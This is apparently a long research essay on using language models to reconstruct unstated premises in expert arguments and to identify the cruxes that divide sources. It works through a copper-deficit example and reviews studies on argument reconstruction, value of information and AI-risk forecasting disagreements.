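| Method | Valid reconstructions | Wins against GAAR on faithfulness, ties excluded |
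|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 80.8% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 60.8% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | 59.2% | 44.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.8% | 26.4% |
| AAR | 100% | 21.4% |
| GAAR with Walton's 60 schemes | 100% | 46.5% |

GAAR's reconstructions were all valid because its loop keeps sending back invalid ones. GPT-5.2 with a plain prompt nearly tied with GAAR on faithfulness. The solver therefore guarantees that no logical step is missing, but a strong model can apparently capture the author's meaning about as well without it.

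To check the judge, a human expert reviewed 120 of its pairwise decisions and found 89.2% correct. Given the sample size, the true accuracy is plausibly between 82% and 94%. The sample covered comparisons with AAR, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the 60-scheme version of GAAR, but not with GPT-5.2. A judge that is wrong about one time in ten cannot determine the winner when the result is as close as 48.8% to 51.2%. The judge was also the same model that GAAR ran on, which could have favoured GAAR. The expert separately checked 209 translations into logic and found 99.0% correct.

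Ryu and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges, this time under a rule that a valid reconstruction automatically beat an invalid one. GPT-5.2 won 33% to 41% of its comparisons with GAAR, depending on the judge. Much of that margin comes from the validity rule, which lowered GPT-5.2's share of wins with the original judge from 48.8% to 33.3%.

The main version of GAAR uses four argument types: deduction, induction, analogy, and inference to the best explanation. Giving the model all 60 of Walton's schemes brought no clear benefit. The 60-scheme version won 46.5% of its contests against the main version under the original judge, and about half under the other two judges. A person may still find the schemes' critical questions useful.

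Feedback on faithfulness mattered far more. Without it, the engine won only 25.3% of its contests with the full version. It won 38.2% when a single general question about faithfulness replaced the three tests. Dropping parsimony alone made almost no difference (48.6%).

Someone building this step could reasonably start with a strong model and a plain prompt, then add a judge with separate questions about accuracy and completeness. A solver is worth adding if missing steps are a problem. GPT-5.2 also gave the best reconstructions when it ran GAAR itself, but it cost more than four times as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

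### Premises that satisfy the logic

Two other studies from 2026 generate premises and test them in logic, but don't use a judge to assess faithfulness. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, Feng and Hunter (2026) gave DeepSeek v3.2 a stated premise and a claim, and asked for one, two or three short steps from the premise to the claim. A parser turned each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, and a translator turned the graph into logical formulas. Parts of formulas counted as the same if the similarity of their wording passed a numerical threshold, so "a tiger is walking" could support "a tiger is moving". A solver then checked whether the claim followed.

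One of the two datasets consists of arguments, and the other of short stories in which the opening serves as the premise and the ending as the claim. One story opens by saying that Jane teaches piano to students and ends with her spending the morning drinking coffee and reading. The unstated premise is that no student had a lesson that day. The solver should have derived the claim in 250 cases per dataset, and the table gives the share in which it did.

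| Premises added | Stories | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| The dataset's own | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| One generated step | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| Two generated steps | 66.0% | 49.6% |
| Three generated steps | 71.6% | 56.0% |

The generated premises helped the solver much more than the datasets' own premises did, but this doesn't make them better accounts of what the author assumed. DeepSeek saw the claim before writing steps that led to it, so the steps probably shared more of its wording. The matching is also loose enough that the solver derived almost half of the story endings with no added premise, even though teaching piano, for example, doesn't imply a morning of coffee. However, the system also got better at recognizing cases in which the claim should not follow, with F1 rising from 0.67 with the datasets' own premises to 0.75 on stories and 0.72 on arguments, so the gains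 don't come only from accepting more claims.

Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, made the task easier for the model by telling it whether the premise supported or contradicted the claim. They tested 420 pairs of statements from a collection of short argumentative texts, split equally among supporting, contradicting and unrelated pairs. The solver identified the relation in 42.6% of pairs without generated premises, 51.2% with one, and 55.5% with four, compared with 33.3% for guessing. These figures are inflated as a measure of reasoning because the model wrote premises to establish the answer it already had and wrote none for unrelated pairs, so the solver's input gave away part of the answer.

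One of their examples shows why a reconstruction that scores higher on logic can be worse. The original author argues that landfills are a bad way to handle trash because they produce a lot of odour. Asked for a single premise, the model wrote that odour is a negative environmental impact, which is close to what the author must have meant. Asked for a longer chain, it wrote that odour indicates poor decomposition, that decomposition releases harmful gases, that the gases pollute the air, and that air pollution harms human health. The author may only have thought that landfills smell bad. If the gases turned out to be harmless, the smell would still count against landfills, so Plumer's test would remove the claims about health. If a synthesis kept them, readers might conclude that two experts disagree about a health risk that neither had considered.

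### Why one argument has many completions

As in the landfill example, many different premises can complete the same argument, and logic alone can't choose between them. Let P be the stated reasons, C the conclusion, and X any premise that, together with P, guarantees C. Every such X implies "if P, then C", so this conditional is the weakest premise that completes the argument.

An author who accepts P and C because of P can hardly deny the conditional, so it is the safest premise to attribute. It is also the least useful to a reader. Anything more informative says more, and each addition is something the author might not believe. For A, the candidates run from weak to strong roughly like this:

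- If grid spending rises, a deficit is about 70% likely.
- The new mines will not cover the added demand.
- The three new mines will open too late to cover the added demand.
- No new mine anywhere will open next year.

A reasonable rule of thumb is to stop at the first premise that someone could investigate without having heard the argument. For A, that is the second premise. The rule is a proposal based on Govier's objection to premises that only restate an argument, and none of the experiments described here tests it.

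GAAR does not enforce anything like it. For inductive arguments, Ryu and colleagues deliberately allow a premise that if the evidence is true, so is the conclusion. The resulting argument is valid but may contain nothing to investigate. In one of their reconstructions, the argument against banning animal testing ends with the premise that if animal experiments save human lives, we should not ban all animal testing. Supporters of a ban would probably object that saving human lives does not justify the harm to animals. The reconstruction leaves out that harm, so it doesn't make the disputed value judgement explicit.

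Pastor and Oostdijk required their annotators to complete each argument so that the conclusion followed logically. They acknowledged that this requirement rules out almost nothing on its own, because adding the premise "if the stated premises are true, the conclusion is true" always satisfies it. They therefore used it only to check that no step was missing. To constrain the content, they required each reconstruction to fit a recognizable scheme, and their guidelines exclude conditionals that merely restate the inference.

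Annotators still differed. Agreement beyond chance was 0.516 when they judged only whether anything was missing, and 0.453 when they had to say whether a premise, a conclusion or nothing was missing. The three-label figure ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches of tweets, and most of the variation came from who was annotating. During training, agreement on the simpler question rose from 0.018 in the first practice set to 0.454 in the third, after the researchers defined the topics more narrowly and had trainees write out each argument's structure. It fell to 0.310 in the fourth set, partly because one annotator's work was uneven.

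These figures concern labels, and two people can choose the same label for different reasons. In one tweet, the author is outraged that officials used false data to recommend Covid vaccines for children, and complains of "SOCIALIST control". One annotator's reconstruction included the premise that using false data like this is an outrage and that something must be done. Another's included a much broader claim, that manipulating data and suppressing scientific scrutiny serves an agenda of control rather than public health. A third annotator found no missing premise. Pastor and Oostdijk regard some of this variation as legitimate, since the text supports more than one reading.

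They also found some evidence that disagreement among annotators is worth keeping. In a test set of 149 tweets, a small model identified 60.8% of the incomplete arguments when trained on the annotators' majority labels, and 70.6% when trained on estimated probabilities that reflected their disagreement. The two versions also used different training objectives, so the gain may not come entirely from the labels.

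A synthesis system could similarly reconstruct each source several times, ideally with different models, and keep more than one result. If most versions of A's argument include a premise about supply and only one mentions a strike at existing mines, the supply premise deserves more confidence. This is also only a proposal, since Ryu and colleagues used one model and kept one reconstruction for each argument, though they acknowledge that an argument can have several faithful ones. Agreement between models would not prove that a premise is right, since they may tend to fill gaps in the same way.

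### Charity, and premises the expert would reject

The principle of charity is to choose the most sensible reading when a text allows several. This avoids a straw man, a distorted version of the author's argument that is easier to attack. For example, it would be a straw man to read A as expecting no new mine to open anywhere.

But Govier's warning about critics who are too generous also applies to models. Suppose a model has learned that new mines usually open late and adds this record to A's premises. A's forecast then appears to rest on good evidence that A never cited, and a reader may trust it over B's for that reason. If the model repairs B's argument in the same way, the two forecasts may look equally well supported when they aren't. One way to reduce this risk is to be charitable about what an author meant, but not about how much evidence the author had. If the record on late openings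 is relevant, the synthesis can present it as separate information.

The judge inside GAAR's loop is prompted to follow the principle of charity and prefer the strongest sensible reading of an ambiguous passage. The prompt for comparing finished reconstructions instead tells the judge not to reward one for fixing or improving the author's logic. Ryu and colleagues therefore built GAAR to one standard and scored it by another, and it may have lost some of the close comparisons as a result. Anyone combining such components should choose one standard first. For a synthesis, the stricter one is usually better, because readers often need to know about gaps in an expert's argument.

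An expert may reject part of even a careful reconstruction. A might object, "I never assumed that the mines would be late. I think they'll open on time and produce very little." The premise "the mines will open late" would then be wrong, but the weaker premise, "the new mines will not cover the added demand," would still fit A's view, which is a practical reason to prefer it. If A rejected that too, the next question would be how a deficit could arise when supply covers demand. A good answer, such as an expected strike, would show that the reconstruction had missed something. If A had no answer, the forecast would still depend on the premise, even though A rejected it.

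Experts may also rely on premises they would not admit to. In *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for unstated criteria in peer review. They gave a language model pairs of papers with clearly different review scores, had it propose explanations, and repeated this on the pairs that remained unexplained. The model's first explanations, such as theoretical rigour, correlated moderately with what reviewers praised in their comments (0.49). Later explanations, which included good storytelling, accounted for more of the scores but correlated slightly negatively with the comments (-0.14). Reviewers apparently rewarded something they avoided mentioning, but the result could also reflect the language model's own judgment, since it decided which hypotheses fitted each pair.

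That method needs thousands of verdicts to reveal a pattern, so a model that reads one forecast and declares what its author secretly believes is guessing. The most direct check is to ask the author, but Ryu and colleagues and Pastor and Oostdijk all relied on outside readers instead. When asking is impossible, the system can record how it arrived at each premise so that someone else can challenge it. For A, the entry might read: "The forecast depends on new mines not covering the added demand. A does not state this. If it were false, rising grid spending would not support a figure of 70%. The text does not show whether the mines would be late or too small."

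## Finding which premises divide the sources

Most of the premises reconstructed from the two copper forecasts don't explain why the analysts disagree. Analyst A's forecast depends on grid spending raising copper use next year, for instance, but B would probably accept that too. To find the premises that do explain the disagreement, it helps to turn each one into a neutral question, work out how each analyst would answer, and ask whether a different answer would change either forecast.

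| Question | A | B | Would the answer change a forecast? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will grid spending raise copper use next year? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Does the market start with a large surplus? | No | No | Yes | Shared |
| Will grid spending keep rising for ten years? | Yes | Perhaps not | No | Idle |
| Will the three mines open late? | Yes | No | Yes | Crux |

Shared premises matter to the forecasts but can't explain why the forecasts differ. The analysts may disagree about idle premises, but neither forecast depends on them, so Plumer's test should already have removed most of them. Only the last question in the table belongs at the centre of a synthesis.

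### Crux and double crux

The term comes from conversation. Duncan Sabien described the technique in 2017 for CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills in workshops. Sabien uses the word strictly: giving up a crux would be enough to make a person give up the conclusion. Suppose two people disagree about a claim X. A double crux is another claim, Y, with these properties:

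- One person believes Y and the other does not.
- If the person who accepts X stopped believing Y, that would be enough to make them reject X.
- If the person who rejects X came to believe Y, that would be enough to make them accept X.

In Sabien's example, two people disagree about whether middle school students should wear uniforms. One thinks they should, because uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. The other thinks this is far too optimistic. If each would switch sides on learning that the other was right about this effect, they have found a double crux. Sabien counts this as progress even before anyone checks the facts, because the two now agree on what the answer depends on.

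Read strictly, the definition means that X and Y are either both true or both false, but Y is useful because it is easier to investigate. Nobody can directly observe whether students "should" wear uniforms, but a school could measure whether teasing about clothes falls after it introduces them. If Y is still too abstract, Sabien suggests repeating the search until it reaches something people can research or test.

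The opening date of the mines is a double crux for the copper analysts if each would move to the other side of 50% on learning that the other was right about the date. Many real disagreements don't depend on a single premise in this way. Sabien mentions people who have eight beliefs supporting a conclusion, any five of which would be enough. None of these beliefs is a crux in the strict sense, though losing several would change the conclusion.

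Sabien advises people to look for their own cruxes before hearing their partner's, which also supports reconstructing each source separately. But the technique relies on people knowing their own beliefs better than anyone else does, and a model that reads a finished report can't ask its author anything. The evidence for double crux also comes mostly from CFAR's own experience. In *Double Crux*, a later chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien still describes the material's status as "Preliminary/tentative".

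### How much of the copper gap the mines explain

Forecasts rarely depend on a premise completely, so it is useful to put numbers on the dependence. Suppose that both analysts accept a 75% chance of a deficit if the mines are late and a 20% chance if they open on time. A thinks the mines are 90% likely to be late, and B thinks they are 20% likely to be. Each forecast is then an average of the two cases, weighted by how likely the analyst thinks each one is:

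P(deficit) = P(late) × P(deficit if late) + P(on time) × P(deficit if on time)

For A, this gives 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.695, which A rounded to 70%. For B, it gives 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.31. If both analysts learn that the mines will be late, they move to 75%, and if they learn that the mines will open on time, they move to 20%. Either answer closes the whole gap of 38.5 percentage points.

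When two analysts agree on the chance of a deficit in each case, as here, the gap is a simple product:

gap = (difference over how likely lateness is) × (difference that lateness makes)

In this example, the product is 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.385. The first factor is zero when the sources share the premise, and the second is zero when the premise doesn't affect their conclusions, so neither kind of premise contributes to the gap.

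### Value of information

A related question is how much each analyst would learn from the answer. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure this as value of information, the amount by which the answer is likely to reduce uncertainty about the main question. They measure uncertainty by entropy. For a probability x, it is

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x)

Entropy is 1 bit at 50%, where a person has no idea which way the question will go, and 0 at complete certainty. Let p be the current forecast, q the chance that the answer to the crux is yes, and p₁ and p₀ the forecasts after a yes and a no. The value of information is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer:

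VOI = H(p) − q H(p₁) − (1 − q) H(p₀)

In the copper case, H(0.75) is 0.811 bits and H(0.20) is 0.722.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the current forecast | H(0.695) = 0.887 | H(0.31) = 0.893 |
| Average entropy after the answer | 0.9 × 0.811 + 0.1 × 0.722 = 0.802 | 0.2 × 0.811 + 0.8 × 0.722 = 0.740 |
| Value of information | 0.085 bits | 0.153 bits |

The answer is worth less to A because A already expects the mines to be late, and confirmation would raise A's forecast only from 69.5% to 75%. The answer would remove about 10% of A's initial uncertainty and about 17% of B's. They would no longer disagree about the deficit, but both would still be quite unsure about it.

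Value of information therefore doesn't measure disagreement. If both analysts thought the mines were 50% likely to be late, they would agree on a forecast of 47.5%. Learning the opening date would still be worth 0.232 bits to each of them, more than to either in the original example. A reader trying to predict the copper market would want to know about such a question, but it would not explain why two experts differ.

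### When the mines are only part of the dispute

The two forecasts could also hide a different disagreement. Suppose the analysts hold these views instead:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the mines are late | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of a deficit if they are late | 80% | 55% |
| Chance of a deficit if they are on time | 55% | 15% |
| Forecast | 70% | 31% |

The published figures are the same as before, and the wording of the two reports could be too. But if the mines are late, the analysts will still be 25 points apart, and if the mines open on time, they will be 40 points apart, slightly more than the original 39. Once the opening date is known, the expected gap is 31 points by A's estimate of lateness (0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 40) and 34 by B's, a reduction of only five to eight points.

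Analyst A is more worried about a deficit whether or not the mines open on time, so some other premise must be dividing the analysts, perhaps how much copper the new grids need. A synthesis that attributed the whole disagreement to the mines would be wrong, and it would lead readers to expect the analysts to agree once the mines opened on time.

Ranking questions only by value of information would not catch this mistake. In the second version, the opening date is still worth 0.130 bits to B, nearly as much as before, although it explains little of the disagreement. To find the premises that divide two sources, a synthesizer has to estimate how far apart the sources would be after each answer.

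### An attempt with real experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with people who disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents worked together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

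The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, and the 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Participants read background material, argued on an online forum, and met in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarize each other's views and suggest possible cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

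Participants and researchers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all about whether an event would happen by 2030. The researchers turned the most promising ones into precise questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider catastrophe if the event happened. The copper calculation uses the same two kinds of estimate.

Rosenberg and colleagues then scored the questions on two measures. Value of information is how much the answer is expected to change one person's belief. Value of discrimination is how much it is expected to change the difference between two people's beliefs. A question is a convergent crux if the answer is expected to reduce their disagreement, and a divergent crux if it is expected to increase it. In the second copper example, the opening date is a weak convergent crux.

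The best convergent crux, meaning the question whose answer was expected to narrow the disagreement most, was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organization would find by 2030 that an AI could replicate itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics doubted theoretical arguments about AI risk but said they would take a demonstration seriously. Concerned participants would worry less if years of progress passed without one. For the median pair of opponents, though, the answer was expected to narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by 5.35%.

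At least half of the participants in each group had a question that was 5% to 10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who thinks the catastrophe is 25% likely. This person gives another event a 20% chance, and would lower the forecast to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. By the entropy formula, learning whether the event happened would reduce the person's uncertainty by 0.042 bits on average, or about 5%. That is roughly half the percentage reduction that A would get from learning the opening date in the original copper example.

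Nobody changed their forecast much during the project either. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to governments and the public taking AI more seriously that spring, rather than to anything a sceptic had said.

Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

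### Why the cruxes explained so little

The two groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. They were uncertain about different things. Concerned participants cared most about alignment, meaning whether developers can get AI systems to pursue the intended goals. Sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and about AI systems visibly seeking power. The groups had many cruxes but few double cruxes, because research that resolved one group's doubts would often not change the other group's views.

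Some of the most popular topics in the public debate, such as the near-term economic effects of AI, turned out to be weak cruxes. A model synthesizing expert sources therefore can't assume that the topic two experts argue about most is the one that divides them.

The two groups disagreed more about the longer term. The median concerned participant gave 2045 as the year when AI will replace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the world, and the median sceptic gave 2450. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. They were also more willing to trust arguments with many theoretical steps. These are hidden premises, but no event before 2030 would settle them, so a search limited to near-term questions could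 not find them.

The Forecasting Research Institute explains this more generally in its summary of the project. People who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would bring them much closer, because if there were one, they would already disagree less. The original copper example is an exception, since one question closes the whole gap, but those analysts had never compared notes. Experts who have argued for years have probably already settled the easy cruxes, so a synthesis of their views will likely need to name several premises that each explain a small part of the disagreement.

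One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. People can reasonably learn from the answer, but it would be useless in a synthesis because it gives the reader no reason to believe one side over the other. Questions with high scores still need a check that they are about the subject itself.

The figures also rest on what participants predicted they would think, and people may react differently when an event happens. The researchers can compare predicted and actual changes of mind in 2030, when most of the questions resolve. They did not measure how the questions depend on one another, so it is unclear how much several answers together would close the gap.

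### Asking experts what would change their minds

In a related project, the same institute tested whether interviews could produce better questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would significantly change that estimate. They usually worked forward in time, estimating the chance of each event assuming the previous one had happened. This produced a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event raises or lowers the chance of what follows. A tree handles premises that depend on one another better than a list does.

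McCaslin and colleagues turned the interview answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how much each one would change their view. The team compared 13 of these questions with the ten most popular suitable questions about AI on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. The best interview question resolved an average of 6.34% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

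The comparison somewhat favours the interviews, because platforms don't choose questions for how much they reveal about extinction. The sample was also only eight people, and some of their forecasts took less than a minute. The result still supports asking experts directly what would change their conclusions, instead of collecting whatever people discuss most. The main drawback is the work of conducting more than 20 interviews and carefully writing 75 questions, though McCaslin and colleagues suggest language models could do some of it.

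The two projects also show that a question's importance doesn't indicate whether a particular answer would raise or lower an expert's estimate of the risk. Experts in the interview study thought extinction more likely if AI systems had, for example, frozen the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year. In the adversarial collaboration, concerned participants thought catastrophe less likely after incidents in which AI killed many people or did great damage, mostly because they expected such incidents to make leaders and the public act. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that only four to six experts answered each question in the interview study, and that the wording differed between the projects. Even so, two sources could easily agree that an event matters and draw opposite conclusions from it, so a synthesizer should record what each source would conclude from each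 answer.

### Whether models can propose good questions

Dai and colleagues built CruxBench to test how well language models find informative questions. They took 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events and prices reflect how likely traders think those events are. A model received one question with up to ten news articles and proposed a yes-or-no question that should be settled within a given 30-day window. Another model then searched the news to find out when and how the proposed question was settled. Human reviewers agreed with 92.6% of these results.

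The score depends on how far the market moved. Dai and colleagues took the average price over the 24 hours before the proposed question was settled, p, and over the 24 hours after, p′, and calculated the change in bits:

KL(p, p′) = p′ log₂ (p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂ ((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

This measure, called KL divergence, is useful because the formula for value of information requires the forecasts after both a yes and a no, and only one of those answers occurs. Averaged over many questions, KL divergence gives the same result as the formula, as long as prices behave like well-calibrated beliefs. In the copper example, A's forecast would move by 0.011 bits if the mines were late and by 0.754 bits if they were on time. Weighting these by A's probabilities for the two outcomes, 90% and 10%, again gives 0.085 bits.

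Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.016 bits. A question settled at a random moment in the window would score 0.007, because prices are always moving. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (0.014) and GPT-5.4 (0.013) also did significantly better than random timing, but the other five models didn't. Picking the moment of the largest price change in hindsight would score 0.129, but no forecaster could achieve that, because some of those moves were noise or surprises.

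Newer models would probably do better. Scores rose with general ability across the eight models (a correlation of 0.90), and the study left out the latest models because their training data might have included the outcomes of the events. The scores also measure a useful skill, since other models' average squared error on the main questions fell from 0.198 to 0.176 when Dai and colleagues gave them the answers to Claude's questions.

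Small differences in wording greatly affected a question's score. One market was about whether the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude asked whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 asked whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. Police arrested two suspects on October 25 and the market moved at once, so Claude's question scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after the price had adjusted, so DeepSeek's question scored 0.002 bits.

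"Will the copper mines open late?" could refer to the first shipment of ore or to full production, and traders might react to a construction delay long before either date. A synthesis should use the version of the question that the analysts' conclusions depend on, and a reader should be able to tell when that question has been answered.

CruxBench tests whether questions inform the market as a whole, not whether a model can explain a disagreement. Other news can also move a price at the same time. Still, the results suggest caution about letting a model pick the important questions from general knowledge.

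### Comparing texts in pairs

A model might do better by looking for differences between finished arguments. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested this on a model's own forecasts. When a model answers the same question several times, its answers and the assumptions behind them vary. Reber and colleagues define a crux as a question that these forecasts answer differently and whose answer could have changed the conclusion.

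They compared three ways of finding cruxes:

- Ask a model in advance which questions its forecasts will disagree on.
- Have a model read one finished forecast and extract the cruxes from it.
- Have a model read two finished forecasts and name the factual questions on which they differ, then repeat this for every pair.

The forecasts covered 59 games in a US college basketball tournament, with nine forecasts per game, and 15 events from the forecasting platform Metaculus, with about 30 forecasts per event. For one event, a possible bankruptcy filing by Frontier Airlines, the model predicted that the forecasts would differ over whether the airline would keep enough cash. Comparing the forecasts also turned up a rival airline's recent bankruptcy, which the model had not listed in advance.

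The prompt for comparing two forecasts asks the model to find a specific factual premise on which they disagree. The model states it as a neutral yes-or-no question and records each forecast's answer. It compares forecasts even when they reach the same conclusion, since one might favor a team because it rarely loses the ball, while another might favor the same team for its rebounding despite predicting that it will lose the ball often.

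Nine forecasts make 36 pairs, and each pair yields between four and five cruxes, many of which repeat one another. Reber and colleagues treat two cruxes as the same if the same evidence would confirm or refute both. Checking every match takes about 13,000 comparisons per game, and about a million per event with 30 forecasts. To reduce the computation, they replaced the LLM judge with a reranker, a model that scores how well two passages match without writing any text. They estimate that the reranker used 86 times less computing power than a judge would have.

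The savings reduce accuracy. On 2,000 test pairs of cruxes, the method separated 97.6% of the pairs that an LLM judge considered different, but grouped only 67.6% of those the judge considered the same. The judge found only 34 matching pairs, and just three of them matched an advance crux with one from the comparisons. Three pairs are too few to show how accurate the method is on these matches, which matter most. The researchers also didn't compare the judge's decisions with human ones.

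### Fewer matches than a random shuffle

To compare the advance list with the list from the pairs, Reber and colleagues took up to 25 cruxes from each, pooled them, and grouped those with the same meaning. The overlap is the share of groups that contain cruxes from both lists. A raw percentage is hard to interpret because a crux with no match forms its own group, which can never count as shared.

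They therefore calculated a permutation baseline by keeping the groups fixed, shuffling the labels that record which list each crux came from, and averaging the overlap over 1,000 shuffles. With 25 cruxes from each list, for example, a group of two has a 51% chance of containing one from each after a shuffle. If the lists covered the same questions in the same proportions, the real overlap should be close to the baseline.

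For the basketball games, the overlap was 13.4%, against a baseline of 39.2%, and 55 of the 59 games fell below their own baseline. For the Metaculus events, the overlap was 39.9%, against a baseline of 70.9%. The model's advance questions were often sensible, but they tended to cluster separately from the questions on which its forecasts differed.

Part of the difference was how specific the questions were. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model produced a question about whether free throws would be decisive, while one crux from the comparisons was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific advance questions, the gap between overlap and baseline shrank from 24.7 points to 16.4, but only because the baseline fell while the overlap stayed at about 17%. Three other model families also scored below their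 baselines.

Reading one finished forecast identified cruxes better than predicting them in advance. For basketball, the advance predictions had an overlap of 18.8%, against a baseline of 25.1%, and for Metaculus their overlap was about the same as the baseline. But the cruxes from one finished basketball forecast still matched only 28.6% of those that the comparisons found.

These results have limitations. In the Metaculus test, the model that predicted the cruxes never saw the web pages that the forecasts relied on, so it had little chance of predicting some of them. The basketball test avoids this problem because the model read all the same scouting reports, but that model, GPT-5.4 nano, is small, and a larger one might predict better.

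The more serious limitation is that the study counts every crux equally. Two forecasts may differ on whether a team forced 23 turnovers in one earlier game, even if the answer has little effect on either forecast. Reber and colleagues did not calculate the value of information for any crux, so some that the model failed to predict may have had almost no effect on the forecasts. Comparing texts in pairs identifies their disagreements, but it takes a further step to determine which of them matter.

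### From a model's forecasts to experts' reports

Reber and colleagues studied only forecasts written by language models, so applying these results to human experts is an inference. Experts differ in training, information and values, while repeated forecasts from one model differ partly by chance. Experts also write for readers who share their background, so they may leave more premises unstated. A method that compares what two texts contain could miss a premise that neither mentions.

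Still, the results give some reason to compare the texts before deciding what divides them. This comparison works well after the model has reconstructed each source separately. A's report never mentions mines, so a model reading it alone may get no further than "new supply will not cover the added demand". After reading B's report, the model can consider when the mines will open and go back to check whether A's argument would still hold if they opened on time, without assuming that A must hold the opposite of B's view.

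The following proposal combines the methods above to compare several experts. No study has tested it as a whole.

1. Reconstruct each source's argument separately.
2. Compare the sources in pairs, using both the texts and the reconstructions, and write each difference as a neutral question.
3. Merge questions that the same evidence would settle.
4. For each question, estimate how each source would answer it and what each would conclude after a yes and after a no. Check these estimates against the texts, and drop questions that would not change any conclusion.
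5. Rank the rest by how much of the disagreement they would remove, and estimate how much would remain.

This takes little compute for the number of sources in a typical synthesis. Five experts make ten pairs. If each pair yielded as many cruxes as the basketball forecasts did, there would be about 45 cruxes to merge, and an LLM judge could check the roughly 1,000 possible matches between them.

The estimates in the fourth step are the weakest part. Experts seldom publish what they would conclude if a premise were false, so a model has to guess unless someone can ask them. It can try a range of plausible values and see whether the ranking changes. If the opening date ranks first whether A's chance of lateness is 70% or 95%, the exact figure matters little. If small changes reorder the list, the model should name more than one candidate.

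Some premises don't fit the calculation. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, sorts the speakers' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Learning when a mine opens can settle a factual premise, but no observation will settle whether punishment should deter crime or repay a wrong. A moral premise like that can still be the main disagreement between two sources. Instead of calculating a value in bits for it, the model can work out what each source would conclude if it accepted the other's principle.

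## Using debates between models to expose premises

When nobody can ask the experts what they would conclude if a premise were false, two language models can stand in for them and question each other, one arguing Analyst A's case and the other Analyst B's. Finding gaps in the other's argument helps each model's case, and an unstated premise is a natural target because the source offered no evidence for it.

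The procedure could run as follows. It is a proposal, and the experiments described below test only parts of it.

1. Give each model one source's text and have it argue for that source's conclusion, quoting the text wherever it can.
2. Have each model ask what the other's conclusion depends on, and whether the conclusion would survive if a particular claim were false.
3. Require each model to label any claim that it adds to its source's text.
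4. Have a third model record every unstated claim that either side had to defend, along with the defence. This model doesn't pick a winner.
5. Apply Plumer's test to each recorded claim, using the original text.

With the copper forecasts, the model arguing for B might first ask why the copper from three new mines won't cover what the power grids need. A never mentions mines, so the model arguing for A has nothing to quote. It replies that new mines usually open late and labels this as its own addition. B's side asks whether the chance of a deficit would still be 70% if the mines opened on time, and A's side admits it would be much lower. A's side then asks how B knows the mines will open in spring. B's side can only quote the sentence that gives the date.

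The third model would record something like this:

> A's forecast depends on an unstated premise that the new mines will not cover the added demand. The model arguing for A defended this premise by claiming that the mines will open late, which is not in A's text. B's forecast depends on the mines opening in spring. B states this date but gives no evidence for it.

The label separates the model's guess about late openings from what A wrote. Comparing the two reports would also have identified the mines, but the debate adds a follow-up question about what A would conclude if the mines opened on time. The answer is the kind of estimate needed to rank the cruxes, though here it is still a model's guess about A.

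### Where the idea comes from

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate for a different purpose, to help people judge answers from AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

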